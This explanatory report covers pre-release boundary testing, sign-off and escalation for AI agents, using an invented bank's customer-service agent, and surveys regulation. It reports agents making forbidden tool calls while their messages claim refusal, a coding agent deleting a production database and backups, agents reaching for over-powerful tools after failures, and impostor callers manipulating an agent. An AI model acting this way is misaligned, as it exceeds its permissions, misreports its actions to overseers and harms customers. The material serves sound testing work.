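# Testing the limits of AI models before release: coverage, sign-off by risk tier, and escalation when customers could be harmed

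## What the procedure is and who takes part

An organisation must decide whether an AI system is safe enough before releasing it to customers. Some organisations follow a fixed procedure in which they test the system across the full range of what it could do, a named senior person signs off the results, and the most dangerous cases go to a higher authority. US supervisors have asked banks to do something similar with their statistical models since 2000, and testers in the UK government later drew up a version for AI.

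The procedure has five steps:

1. List the actions. The team writes down everything the system could do in the setting where it will run, whether or not anyone means it to. That set is the *action space*.
2. Test them. Testers put the system through those actions and record the *coverage*, which is the share of a defined set of actions, conditions or sequences that the tests exercised. Since tests only sample what could happen, the testers also work out an *upper bound*: the highest failure rate still consistent with the results at a stated level of confidence.
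3. Assign a *risk tier*, a class of uses that share the same minimum testing and the same level of approval.
4. Have the sponsor agree the results. The *sponsor* is the named senior person who wants the system deployed and answers for its use. *Sign-off* is a recorded decision to accept the test results and release the system, with any conditions.
5. Escalate if the case crosses a harm threshold. An *escalation threshold* is a condition, fixed in advance, that moves the decision from the sponsor to a higher body. The harm in question is harm to *third parties*, meaning anyone outside the deploying organisation whom the system can affect, customers included.

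The steps depend on one another. Testers cannot cover an action that nobody listed, and a sponsor cannot sensibly agree the results without knowing what the tests left out. The steps do not strictly follow their numbered order, because the tier sets the minimum amount of testing, so a team needs at least a provisional tier before testing starts. Boban (2025), in *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a framework for UK public bodies, puts an initial risk classification first and uses it to guide how deep the tests go. Bad results may then move the system into a higher tier.

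### An invented bank

In a fictional example, a retail bank wants to release an AI agent for customer service. The agent has five tools, which let it look up an account, answer a question, refund up to £500 per customer per day, change a customer's contact details, and freeze or unfreeze a card. It will handle 200,000 conversations a month. All the figures are invented.

At that volume, a fault that appears in one conversation in 10,000 would appear about 20 times a month. The harm, and who suffers it, would depend on the tool. The bank bears most of the loss from a refund that nobody was owed. A wrong change of contact details may send a customer's security codes to a stranger, and a card frozen in error can leave someone unable to pay at a till.

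### Models, systems and agents

In banking, a model has long meant a method for turning data into numbers. US supervisors adopted a definition in 2011 that covers any quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to produce "quantitative estimates". *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) reproduces that definition for banks under the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). A credit score fits the definition well, but the large language model inside a customer-service agent fits it badly because it produces text, some of which is instructions to software.

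An *AI system* is a model together with the software, data and tools through which it acts. The same language model could run in both the bank's agent and a search tool for the bank's staff, but only the agent could refund money. Tests of the model alone would miss that difference. Boban's framework uses "testing" for the whole system, including its interfaces and data flows, and "evaluation" for the model within it.

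An *agent* is an AI system that plans, acts through tools, observes the result and repeats. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), uses this loop to distinguish an agent from a single prompt or a fixed workflow. In the report, "plans" means only that the system produces outputs that would look like planning if they came from a person. The report divides an agent into three parts. The model does the planning. The "harness" runs the loop by turning the model's outputs into actions and feeding the outcomes back, and it may stop at checkpoints that require a person's approval. The "scaffold" gives the model its tools and other services, such as memory.

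The split matters to a tester because the permissions may be set in any of these places. If the bank's £500 limit is in the refund tool's code, the agent cannot pay out £600, whatever a caller says. If the limit is only in the model's written instructions, a £600 refund is part of the action space, even though the model and the policy are the same.

### Judging an agent by its actions

A chatbot that only talks can be judged by reading what it wrote. Members of a UK industry forum gave chatbots as their example of a low-risk use in the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Public-Private Forum final report* (2022), presumably with such systems in mind. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) describes agents that can also use tools. On each turn the agent either sends a message or makes a tool call, and the customer does not see the tool calls.

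A model that refuses a harmful request in chat may still act on it when it has tools. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models matched versions of the same requests, once as plain chat and twice with tools available. The requests came from finance, healthcare, education and law. The researchers wrote 20 rules, one per tool, to flag forbidden calls automatically, including calls that left out a required approval. Of the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to a forbidden call when the model had tools and an ordinary prompt. Adding a safety instruction narrowed the gap between chat and tool behavior in all five models but did not eliminate it in any of them.

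Those percentages should not be applied to a current commercial agent. The models had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, several were old by 2026, and the prompts in the tool versions named particular tools, so some of the gap may come from the wording. But the failure is not limited to small models. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six leading models of the time and found cases in every one where the closing message refused a request although the model had attempted the forbidden tool call in the same run. In the invented bank, an agent might tell a caller it cannot change the phone number on someone else's account just after trying to change it, and a reviewer who checked only the transcript would pass the agent.

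An obvious remedy is to check the accounts afterwards. *τ-bench* (2024), a widely used test of customer-service agents, compares the database at the end of a conversation with the correct one and checks what the agent told the user. In one retail task, the agent succeeds only if the correct return is the only change to the database and the agent's messages contain two correct amounts. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes a banking version with 97 tasks, where success again means that the final database is correct.

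An agent can break a rule and still reach the correct result. *CXBench* (2026), a set of 120 customer-service tasks in banking and five other sectors, includes two runs that end in the same state although only one followed the required process. For example, an agent might process a return without first getting the customer's explicit confirmation, and the records would look the same as if it had. The records would also look the same if the bank's agent unfroze a card without checking the caller's identity and the caller happened to be the real cardholder. To catch these violations, a tester needs the messages, the tool calls in order with their values, and the final state of the accounts.

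### Two meanings of boundary testing

Software testers have long used "boundary" to mean the edge of a range of inputs. Boban gives the example of a benefit open to people with income under £20,000 and savings under £5,000. A tester tries someone who meets both conditions, someone who fails one, and someone who fails both. The tester also tries someone with an income of exactly £20,000, because programmers easily confuse "under" with "up to". For the bank's refund tool, the equivalent tests are refunds of £499.99, £500 and £500.01, a second refund that takes the day's total over the limit, and a pair of refunds on either side of midnight. The 2011 bank guidance includes a related test, in which banks feed extreme values into a model to find where it stops being reliable, which the FDIC text calls the "boundaries of model effectiveness".

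The other meaning concerns permissions, which the tester tries to get the system to exceed. Under the heading of autonomy, Boban tells testers to challenge a system "outside its envelope" and to check that it hands over to a person when it should. *FraudBench* (2026) tests banking agents this way, using simulated callers who want something unsafe. Most tests of customer-service agents reward finishing the customer's request, but in *FraudBench* the right result may be to refuse, pass the case to someone else, or leave a fraud control in place.

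A caller to the invented bank might say she is ringing for her elderly father, ask the agent to change the phone number on his account, and then ask it to unfreeze his card. The phone number is valid, the card is real, and no value in the conversation is near the edge of any range. But if the caller is an impostor and the agent complies, it will have given her control of the account through two routine tool calls.

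Good results on one kind of test are weak evidence of good results on the other. The refund tool may reject £500.01 every time, while a persistent caller talks the agent into refunding £500 a day for a week over a made-up complaint. The procedure therefore defines *boundary testing* to include both kinds. The term means testing a system at and beyond the limits of what it is permitted to do, as well as in ordinary use.

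Testing has to include ordinary use because an agent that does very little will look safe. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, Command R 7B had the lowest rate of forbidden calls, but it made a tool call on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls broke a rule. It used its tools on 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama 3.1 70B. A bank that looked only at the adversarial results might pick the agent that was worst at its job and no less likely to break a rule when it acted.

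### The five roles

Five parties take part. In a small organisation one person may hold more than one role, but the independent reviewer has to come from outside the team building the model.

| Role | What they do | Nearest role in the 2011 US bank guidance | In the invented bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | Makes or configures the system and documents it | Model developer | Digital engineering team |
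| Tester | Designs and runs the tests and records the results | No separate role; developers and validators both test | Quality team in the same department |
| Sponsor | Wants the system deployed, agrees the results, answers for its use | Model owner, in the business unit | Head of customer service |
| Independent reviewer | Checks the tests and may object to release | Validation staff | Model risk unit |
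| Higher body | Decides the cases that cross an escalation threshold | Senior management and its committees, under the board | Executive risk committee |

The arrangement comes from model risk management, banks' practice of guarding against bad decisions based on faulty or misused models. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, had seen banks rely on wrong estimates with serious consequences. In *Risk Modeling* (2000), the OCC asked for validation by people as independent as possible from the model's builders, formal approval before a model entered production, and managers whose seniority matched the size of the risk. The OCC (2011) replaced that bulletin with guidance it wrote with the Federal Reserve, generally known by the Federal Reserve's number for it, SR 11-7. This became the standard reference, and some UK banks also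 used it as a template. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which keeps the principle of independent challenge but excludes generative and agentic AI.

For anyone setting up these roles, the most useful part of the 2011 text explains why the person who wants a model should not be its only judge. According to the FDIC edition, business users do question models, but they are less likely to question a result that works in their favour and tend to look hardest at whatever affects their own performance figures or pay. The sponsor of an AI agent is in the same position. The bank's head of customer service may have a budget that assumes the agent will be live by spring.

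The guidance calls for "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by informed people who can get the model changed. According to the Federal Reserve, this depends on incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers should have no stake in the result, understand both the technique and the line of business, and have enough standing for others to act on their findings. The FDIC text also gives validators explicit authority to escalate their findings, and gives control staff the power to restrict a model's use. Developers and users may be the best people to do some of the testing, provided that an independent party reviews it critically and carries out further checks. The bank's testers can therefore work in the same department as its builders, but its reviewer cannot.

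Guidance written for static models does not carry over so easily to agents. At a June 2021 meeting recorded in the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Public-Private Forum* (2021), Dave Ramsden, a deputy governor of the Bank, said that much of the existing guidance suited static models and that future frameworks might have to look instead at how models behave once they are in use.

The other question is whose harm counts. In the 2011 guidance, model risk leads to financial loss, poor business decisions or damage to the bank's reputation, and the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) defines it as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". In 2022, members of the UK forum wrote in the Bank of England report that current practice might not fully cover harm to consumers and that banks should try to measure it, for instance among people refused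 credit. The fifth step of the procedure uses harm to consumers as the test for escalating a decision. A card frozen in error costs the invented bank almost nothing but can leave a customer unable to buy food or get home. Under a threshold that counted only the bank's losses, the case would never go above the head of customer service.

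## Which rules require testing before release

Few laws require organisations to test AI systems before release, and those laws cover particular uses. The European Union (EU) has a binding rule for trading software and has postponed a wider one for high-risk AI. The US government has ordered its own agencies to test some of their systems. Bank supervisors mostly issue guidance. Ignoring it does not in itself break the law, but a supervisor may take poor testing as a sign of poor management. Some developers have agreed to let governments test the most advanced models.

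### US bank guidance

SR 26-2, the model guidance of April 2026, is looser than the 2011 text it replaced. Three federal agencies issued it jointly, and the OCC numbers it Bulletin 2026-13. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, the OCC wrote that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that a bank will face no supervisory criticism for departing from it. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The guidance still discusses testing, validation and governance, but it excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider such models "novel and rapidly evolving".

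The invented bank's agent would therefore fall outside the guidance. A simple program that issued refunds by fixed rules would too, because the new definition of a model excludes software not based on statistical, economic or financial theory. The OCC said the agencies planned to request information soon on how banks use AI, including agents.

The American Banker opinion article *regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* expects that, despite the exclusion, examiners will still ask a bank how it tests and monitors its agents, on the general ground of safety and soundness. It supports dropping a framework that did not fit language models but considers it risky to put nothing in its place. The label "guidance" may not settle a document's legal status either. The article cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for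 Congress, that the 2011 guidance was a rule under the Congressional Review Act.

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) introduces a framework to help examiners evaluate how banks use "super intelligence". Following an executive order published that October, the OCC applies the term to everything that US law previously called artificial intelligence, including ordinary customer-service chatbots.

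Testing is one of the 16 components of the OCC's framework, which the law firm Morrison Foerster summarizes in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Before deployment, a bank may document what an AI agent is and is not designed to do, which data and systems it may access, what actions it could take, and when a person should review or suspend it. The range, rigor, frequency and independence of the tests may depend on how much is at stake.

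That record would cover a good part of the first step of the procedure, but keeping it is optional for the bank. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that the framework creates no new expectations for banks and that the OCC does not expect them to assess themselves against it. The OCC still expects banks to conduct all their activities, traditional or novel, safely and within the law. A US bank with an untested agent would have to defend itself under that general standard, and it can get a fair idea from the framework of what examiners would ask.

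### Singapore, India and international bodies

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, has set clearer expectations but has given firms a long time to meet them. Its guidelines, issued on 7 October 2026, apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reported that institutions should meet Sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027 and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028. According to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, the earlier date applies to oversight and risk management systems and the later one to controls over an AI system's life cycle.

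The later date probably applies to testing. Simmons & Simmons' *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026), a law firm's overview of the November 2025 draft, lists testing among the life-cycle controls. The draft called for testing proportionate to the risk of each use and for an independent review before deployment, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, another law firm's summary.

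MAS guidelines are not law, so breaching one is not an offence and carries no civil penalty, but MAS may consider a breach when it assesses an institution's risk. MAS plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance on agents would be useful, so a bank that builds its testing around the 2026 text may have to revise those tests before the 2028 deadline.

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) issued principles on 3 December 2026 that resemble the procedure more closely. They cover banks, other lenders and credit information companies. EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026) reported that these firms should sort their models into risk tiers and send high-risk models to the board's risk management committee for approval. They should also have models from outside providers independently validated, even if the provider has supplied its own certificate.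 An Indian bank that bought its customer-service agent could not rely on the vendor's test report alone. The RBI said further requirements specific to AI may follow.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the global financial system, can recommend practices to banks but cannot require them. It consulted on 12 "sound practices" for adopting AI from 10 June to 22 July 2026, and in its press release it "strongly encouraged" boards and senior managers to refer to them (FSB, 2026). In October, the FSB published a report with 12 practices, according to *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption* (Lai, 2026).

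The FSB's draft did not include a separate practice for testing. Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026) lists the draft's life-cycle topics as risk assessment, model selection, data governance, explainability, performance management and human oversight. A bank could include testing under several of these, but a board that used the headings as a checklist might never ask whether anyone had tested the system's limits.

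In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has published examples instead. *AI in financial services* (2026) collects good and poor practice from the FCA's supervision, its contact with industry and its AI Lab, which includes a scheme called AI Live Testing.

### Trading algorithms in the EU

Since January 2018, an EU regulation has required testing of software that trades on financial markets, whether or not the software uses AI. The regulation, Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, is known as RTS 6 (regulatory technical standard 6) and adds detail to MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment markets.

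Under RTS 6, an investment firm must have a method for testing a trading algorithm before deploying or substantially updating it. The method must ensure that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and that it keeps working when markets are under stress. The firm tests in an environment separate from live trading and checks that its system works properly with the trading venue's system. A person designated by senior management must then authorise the release.

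The firm must also limit the first live use by setting caps in advance on things like the number of instruments traded, the value and number of orders, and the number of venues. Once a year, it must review its systems and run stress tests at twice the highest message count and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months.

RTS 6 is the closest equivalent in binding law to the procedure's testing and sign-off steps. It doesn't cover the invented bank's agent, which places no orders on a market. But like a trading algorithm, the agent acts quickly without waiting for a person, and its mistakes can hurt others. The people hurt are customers, who are much less able than traders to absorb the harm.

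### The EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 contains a wider testing duty for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that judge creditworthiness or screen job applicants, and AI safety components in some regulated products. Before placing a system on the market, the provider must test it against measures and probability thresholds that were defined beforehand and suit the system's intended purpose. The provider must also assess the risks of misuse that it could reasonably foresee.

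Providers do not have to comply yet. The duties were originally due in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Even in 2028, the duty probably won't apply to the hypothetical bank's agent. An agent that changes contact details and freezes cards is not on the list of high-risk systems, though one that decides who gets a loan would be. The Act classifies systems mainly by the field they are used in, so a system with powerful tools can fall outside the high-risk category if its field is not listed.

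Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The European Commission has been able to enforce this duty since August 2026. A bank that builds its agent on such a model benefits from those tests, but the developer does not know which tools the bank will attach or what limits it will set on them.

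### US agencies and frontier developers

The US government has set stricter AI testing rules for its own agencies than for banks. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which required federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before deployment. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Tests had to reflect the real-world results the agency expected. If a vendor would not share its code or data, the agency could query the system and observe the outputs, or send the vendor test data and obtain the results. Agencies had a year to comply, after which they had to stop using any high-impact system that did not meet the requirements.

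The memorandum also allowed an agency's chief AI officer to waive a requirement for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer had to report the waiver to OMB, and the agency had to publish a summary. Because the officer works for the agency that wants the system, waivers may get little independent scrutiny unless people outside the agency read those summaries.

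State laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, concentrate on disasters. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their assessments when they release a new model. It does not prescribe any particular test. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

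New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish safety frameworks and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's law adds annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains. These audits can establish whether a developer followed its framework. None of the three laws would help a bank customer whose card an AI agent had frozen by mistake.

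Government testing of frontier models in the United States grew out of agreements with developers. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. More developers made agreements in 2026. This access lets government testers look for problems and report them to the developer, but the 2024 agreements did not let them block a release.

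### Coverage of every possible action

None of these rules requires an organisation to test every action an AI system could take. RTS 6 perhaps goes furthest, because "unintended" behaviour has no fixed list, but it lets the firm decide how many conditions to try. The AI Act covers only the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, and M-25-21 tied tests to expected outcomes. The OCC's framework mentions a record of the actions an agent could take, but does not require a bank to test each one.

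A legal requirement for full coverage would be hard to write, because a caller can phrase a request to the bank's agent in an unlimited number of ways and no bank could test them all. A workable rule would need to specify a finite set, such as every tool at every permission limit, and how much of that set the tests must exercise. An organisation that wants full coverage therefore has to define the set itself, and should not tell its board that the law already defines it.

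### Four ways to write a mandate

A legislator can require tests before release by listing them, by requiring a result, by requiring a process, or by forbidding release without permission. The table gives one example of each.

| Form | Example | Who checks | Penalty | How to comply on paper only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test list | RTS 6 stress tests at twice the recent peak | The firm, then the national regulator | Fines under national law; the maximum for a firm must be at least €5 million or up to 10% of turnover | Tune the system to the known tests, or test a different version from the one in use |
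| Required outcome | AI Act duty that a high-risk system perform consistently for its intended purpose | Usually the provider, then national authorities after release | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large firm | Define the purpose narrowly and choose an easy measure |
| Required process | SB 53 duty to publish and follow a risk framework | The developer, then California's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | Write a framework so vague that no conduct would breach it |
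| Permission before release | California permits for driverless cars | The state's Department of Motor Vehicles | Refusal, suspension or loss of the permit | Submit favourable evidence that the department cannot reproduce |

An inspector can easily check whether a firm ran each test on a fixed list, but the results apply only to the version tested. In 2012 the US trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes after a technician failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. The Securities and Exchange Commission found that old code on that server sent millions of unwanted orders. Perfect test results for the new code would not have prevented the loss.

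An outcome rule lets the organisation choose its own methods, which is useful when technology changes quickly. But it also lets an organisation meet the rule on paper with weak tests. If the bank tested its agent only with polite callers who owned their accounts, it could report consistent performance for the intended purpose. A regulator would have to examine the bank's choice of tests, or wait for complaints, to find the gap.

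Most of the AI texts require or recommend a process, such as risk assessment, testing in proportion to risk, and review. The same process can apply to both a credit model and a customer-service agent. It also produces records, which an auditor can compare with what happened. But the records may describe work that nobody used when deciding whether to release the model. For example, a bank could fix the launch date in January, write the risk assessment in March, and have every document in order by April.

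Permission is the only form that blocks release if nobody acts. Permission can also be withdrawn. In October 2023 California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the permits of the driverless-car company Cruise, partly because, the department said, Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The case also shows the weakness of permits, which is that the authority relies heavily on what the applicant tells it. An internal approver, such as the designated person under RTS 6 or the board committee in India, can have more direct access to the evidence but works for the organisation that wants the release.

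RTS 6 combines several forms of rule: a few fixed tests, required outcomes, a testing process and internal permission. A firm that games one part may therefore still fail another. A bank could copy that structure in its own policy without waiting for a law.

### Whether testing should be compulsory

Boddy and Joseph (2025) argue in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* that regulators should require developers to test agents before deployment, as with stress tests for banks and crash tests for cars, because nobody can assume an agent is safe without testing it. The tests would check whether an agent stays controllable and within set limits under adversarial conditions. Because every developer would use the same scale, regulators could compare companies and hold them accountable when a system failed.

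The scale would measure "agency", which the researchers treat as separate from intelligence. Agency has three parts: how rigidly a system keeps its preferences, how far it operates without human oversight, and how persistently it pursues a goal despite obstacles. The researchers propose to measure each part with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. They argue that this should make it harder for a deceptive model to pass by producing good-looking outputs. Other probes would strengthen or weaken each part.

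Boddy and Joseph acknowledge that the approach still needs empirical validation, and they report no experiment with the probes, so a regulator could not yet put the scale into law. A low agency score would also reveal little about the danger that comes from an agent's tools and permissions. The OCC points out that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. The bank's agent might give up at the first obstacle, ask for help constantly, and still send a customer's security codes to a stranger.

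Their premise still holds at a smaller scale, and harm to outsiders strengthens it. A bank gains from launching early, but its customers suffer much of the harm if the model was badly tested. A bank that spends three extra months on tests may also lose business to a rival that does not. A legal duty to test would put both banks in the same position. Voluntary testing cannot do this, because the organisations most willing to skimp on tests are the least likely to volunteer.

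The most obvious objection is cost. Much of the cost of testing is fixed, so it burdens small banks more than large ones. US supervisors clearly worry about this. They aimed the 2026 guidance mainly at large banks, and in 2025 the OCC clarified that its earlier guidance did not require community banks to validate models every year. The usual answer is to vary the tests with the risk. That reduces the burden on a small bank with a drafting tool, but not on one whose agent can freeze cards, because its customers need the same protection as any other bank's.

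Delay can also harm the people the tests are meant to protect. The OCC expects AI to improve fraud detection and speed up service, and customers go without those benefits while a useful system waits for approval. The American Banker writer similarly argued that applying the old model guidance rigidly to language models was slowing thoughtful deployment.

A capped release, as in RTS 6, would reduce the delay, but it can miss rare faults. Suppose the invented bank first gives its agent 2,000 of the 200,000 monthly conversations. The one-in-10,000 fault from the earlier example would then appear 0.2 times a month on average, instead of 20. This protects customers well, but the bank would have roughly an 82% chance of not seeing the fault in the first month, so not seeing it would be a poor reason to skip the tests.

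The best-supported objection is that tests become outdated quickly. The 2011 US guidance lasted 15 years, and its replacement left out the systems that banks were adopting. The EU postponed its high-risk duties partly because the technical standards were not ready. The OCC plans to update its framework regularly, which keeps it current but gives banks no stable standard to meet.

Becoming outdated is a much bigger problem for a fixed list of tests than for a general duty to test. A law could require an organisation to test before release, record what it left out, and have someone independent review the choice of tests, while a regulator updated the specific tests separately. Even a fixed test can stay current if it depends on something that changes, as the formula in RTS 6 depends on the firm's own recent traffic. No comparable formula exists for the ways a caller might deceive an agent.

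Insurance is a less direct form of pressure. Boddy and Joseph suggest that regulators could require a minimum level of cover and let insurers charge more for riskier agents, much as car insurers once pushed for airbags. This would suit harms that lead to large claims. It would do less for a customer whose card is frozen for a weekend and who never asks for compensation, because unclaimed losses don't raise premiums. The case for a legal duty to test is stronger for harms like that, provided that the duty depends on what the system can do to people and the list of tests can be revised.

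## Listing every action the system could take

The procedure starts with an *action inventory*, a written list of every action the system could take. For each tool the system can call, the inventory lists the values the tool accepts, the data and accounts it can reach, and the states in which the system can call it. The inventory also lists the sequences these calls can form.

### What a system may do, can do and tends to do

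An agent may be able to do more than anyone has permitted. In April 2026, an AI coding agent on a routine task deleted the production database and all the backups of PocketOS, a rental management platform, in nine seconds. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The agent had used an access token, a string of characters that software accepts as proof of authority. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said the company would never have stored the token if it had known that a token made for "routine domain operations" could also delete production data, according to gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026). A list of the actions PocketOS had permitted would have included changes to web domains but omitted deletion, which the token also allowed.

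Finding out which of these actions an agent tends to take requires experiments. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 544 simulated tasks, each with three limited tools and three more powerful ones. Any of the six could complete the task, so the powerful ones were never necessary. The researchers made calls to the limited tools fail because of temporary problems, such as connection errors. Six models used a powerful tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of tasks, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in under 10%. Unnecessary use of powerful tools became more common after failures. GPT-5.2 went straight to a powerful tool in 5 tasks, but used one in 13 after trying one limited tool and in 35 after trying two.

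The inventory has to start from what the system can do, rather than what it is permitted to do or tends to do. Permissions may exist only as written instructions, which a model can fail to follow. Tendencies change when the organisation replaces the model or when the servers are slow, and testers can't measure a tendency towards an action nobody has listed. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, adds that the model determines an agent's tendency to misbehave, but its tools determine whether that misbehaviour can cause harm. Once the list exists, the team marks which actions the agent has permission to take. The team must then either block each remaining action in code or keep it and test it.

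### Filling in the inventory

The harness that runs the agent's loop usually keeps a register of tools, which is a good first draft of the list of actions. *Agentao* (2026), a design for such a harness, records each tool's name, description and input format, whether the tool is read-only, and whether a person must confirm its use.

A register of tools can be much shorter than the list of actions those tools allow. *Less Context, Better Agents* (2026) describes an agent for Microsoft's finance and operations software with 21 tools. Thirteen operate the software's screens, six find and change records directly, and two discover and run further actions stored on the server. Someone who read only the register could miss any number of actions available through those last two tools.

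Tools also differ in how easily a team can list what they do. A narrow tool does one kind of thing, such as sending cryptocurrency, and its inputs show most of what it can do. For a general-purpose tool, such as a web browser or code execution, the inventory has to cover everything the tool could reach, including any stray tokens. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that software can check a call to a narrow tool more easily than the same operation done by clicking on a screen. But an input can have the right form and still be wrong, like the impostor's valid phone number in the earlier example.

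States matter because the same action can be legitimate for one request and excessive for another, as *SkillScope* (2026) explains. Unfreezing a card is routine if its owner froze it after misplacing it, but dangerous if the bank's fraud team froze it.

Suppose the invented bank's engineers first wrote the contact-details tool for branch staff. It accepts any field in a customer's record, including the date of birth the bank uses to identify callers, but the agent's instructions mention only phone numbers, email addresses and postal addresses.

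| Tool | Values it accepts | States that matter | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an account | Any account number | Whether the caller has passed the identity check | Nothing, but it brings private data into the conversation |
| Answer a question | Any text | What the agent has already looked up | What the caller knows and does next |
| Refund | 1p to £500 | Refunds already paid that day | The customer's balance and the bank's money |
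| Change contact details | Any field in the record, date of birth included | Identity check; open fraud alerts | Where security codes go, and who can pass later checks |
| Freeze or unfreeze a card | Any card on the account, on or off | Who froze the card, and why | Whether the customer, or a thief, can pay |

Someone who worked from the agent's instructions would have missed the date of birth. Documents can be wrong about what a tool accepts, so a tester has to try the tool. Reid and colleagues recommend containment testing, in which testers take the place of the model and try to break out of its limits. The bank's tester would send calls directly to the contact-details tool in a copy of the live system and record which fields changed.

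The risk in the row for answering questions is easy to underrate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI systems could fail, notes that an agent with read-only access cannot alter a database directly, but its outputs may still cause harm if they influence people or pass to systems with broader permissions. For example, the bank's agent has no tool for moving a customer's savings, but it could tell her to move them.

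The team should also record who or what can start the agent. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's optional framework lists "who or what may invoke it" among the things a bank may document. Another company's software might call the bank's agent on a customer's behalf, and the identity check might not suit that kind of caller.

### Counting sequences and grouping them

Sequences make the list long. With five tools, the agent can make 5 different single calls, 25 sequences of two calls, 125 of three, and so on. For one to six calls, the total is:

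5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 + 15,625 = 19,530

A computer running one test a minute could finish them all in about two weeks. But the count leaves out values and wording. The refund tool accepts any amount from 1p to £500, so a single refund call has 50,000 versions.

The team therefore groups actions it expects to behave alike into classes, a technique software testers call equivalence partitioning. Testers then use test design methods to choose which members of each class to try.

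Actions can be grouped by their effects. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) scores each action from 0 to 1 on six effects: changing something, running code, reaching outside the environment, reading sensitive data, acting broadly, and leaving something that persists. For each effect, a sequence of actions gets the highest score of any action in it. This is a useful measure of severity, but it ignores order. For example, looking up an account before answering a question may reveal a balance to a stranger, while answering before the lookup reveals nothing, yet both sequences get the same score.

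The bank could keep some of the order and still shorten the list. Only three of its tools change records: refunds, contact details and cards. The team might assume that what matters is which of these the agent uses, and the order in which it first uses each. That gives 16 possibilities:

- none of the three tools (1)
- one of them (3)
- two of them, in either order (6)
- all three, in any order (6)

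Each of the 19,530 sequences falls into exactly one of these 16 classes. The team could then divide each class by whether the caller passed the identity check, failed it, or was never checked by the agent, and by whether the fraud team has frozen the card. This gives 16 × 3 × 2 = 96 classes.

A team can manage 96 classes, but the assumptions behind them may be wrong. The classes treat one refund and six refunds alike, although six might exceed the daily limit. Actions that use none of the three tools can still cause harm, such as reading out a balance to a stranger. The team should write down each assumption and split a class when two of its members behave differently. It can find some of these mistakes before any testing by starting from a harm and working back to the actions that could cause it.

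### Working backwards from a harm

Safety engineers often begin with an accident and look for its causes. In fault tree analysis, which Bell Laboratories developed in 1961 for the Minuteman missile, an analyst breaks an unwanted event into the failures that could combine to cause it. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, criticised the method because it has no rule for when to stop and no way to verify that the analyst has found every cause. The method also focuses on failed components, but software can cause an accident while working exactly as written.

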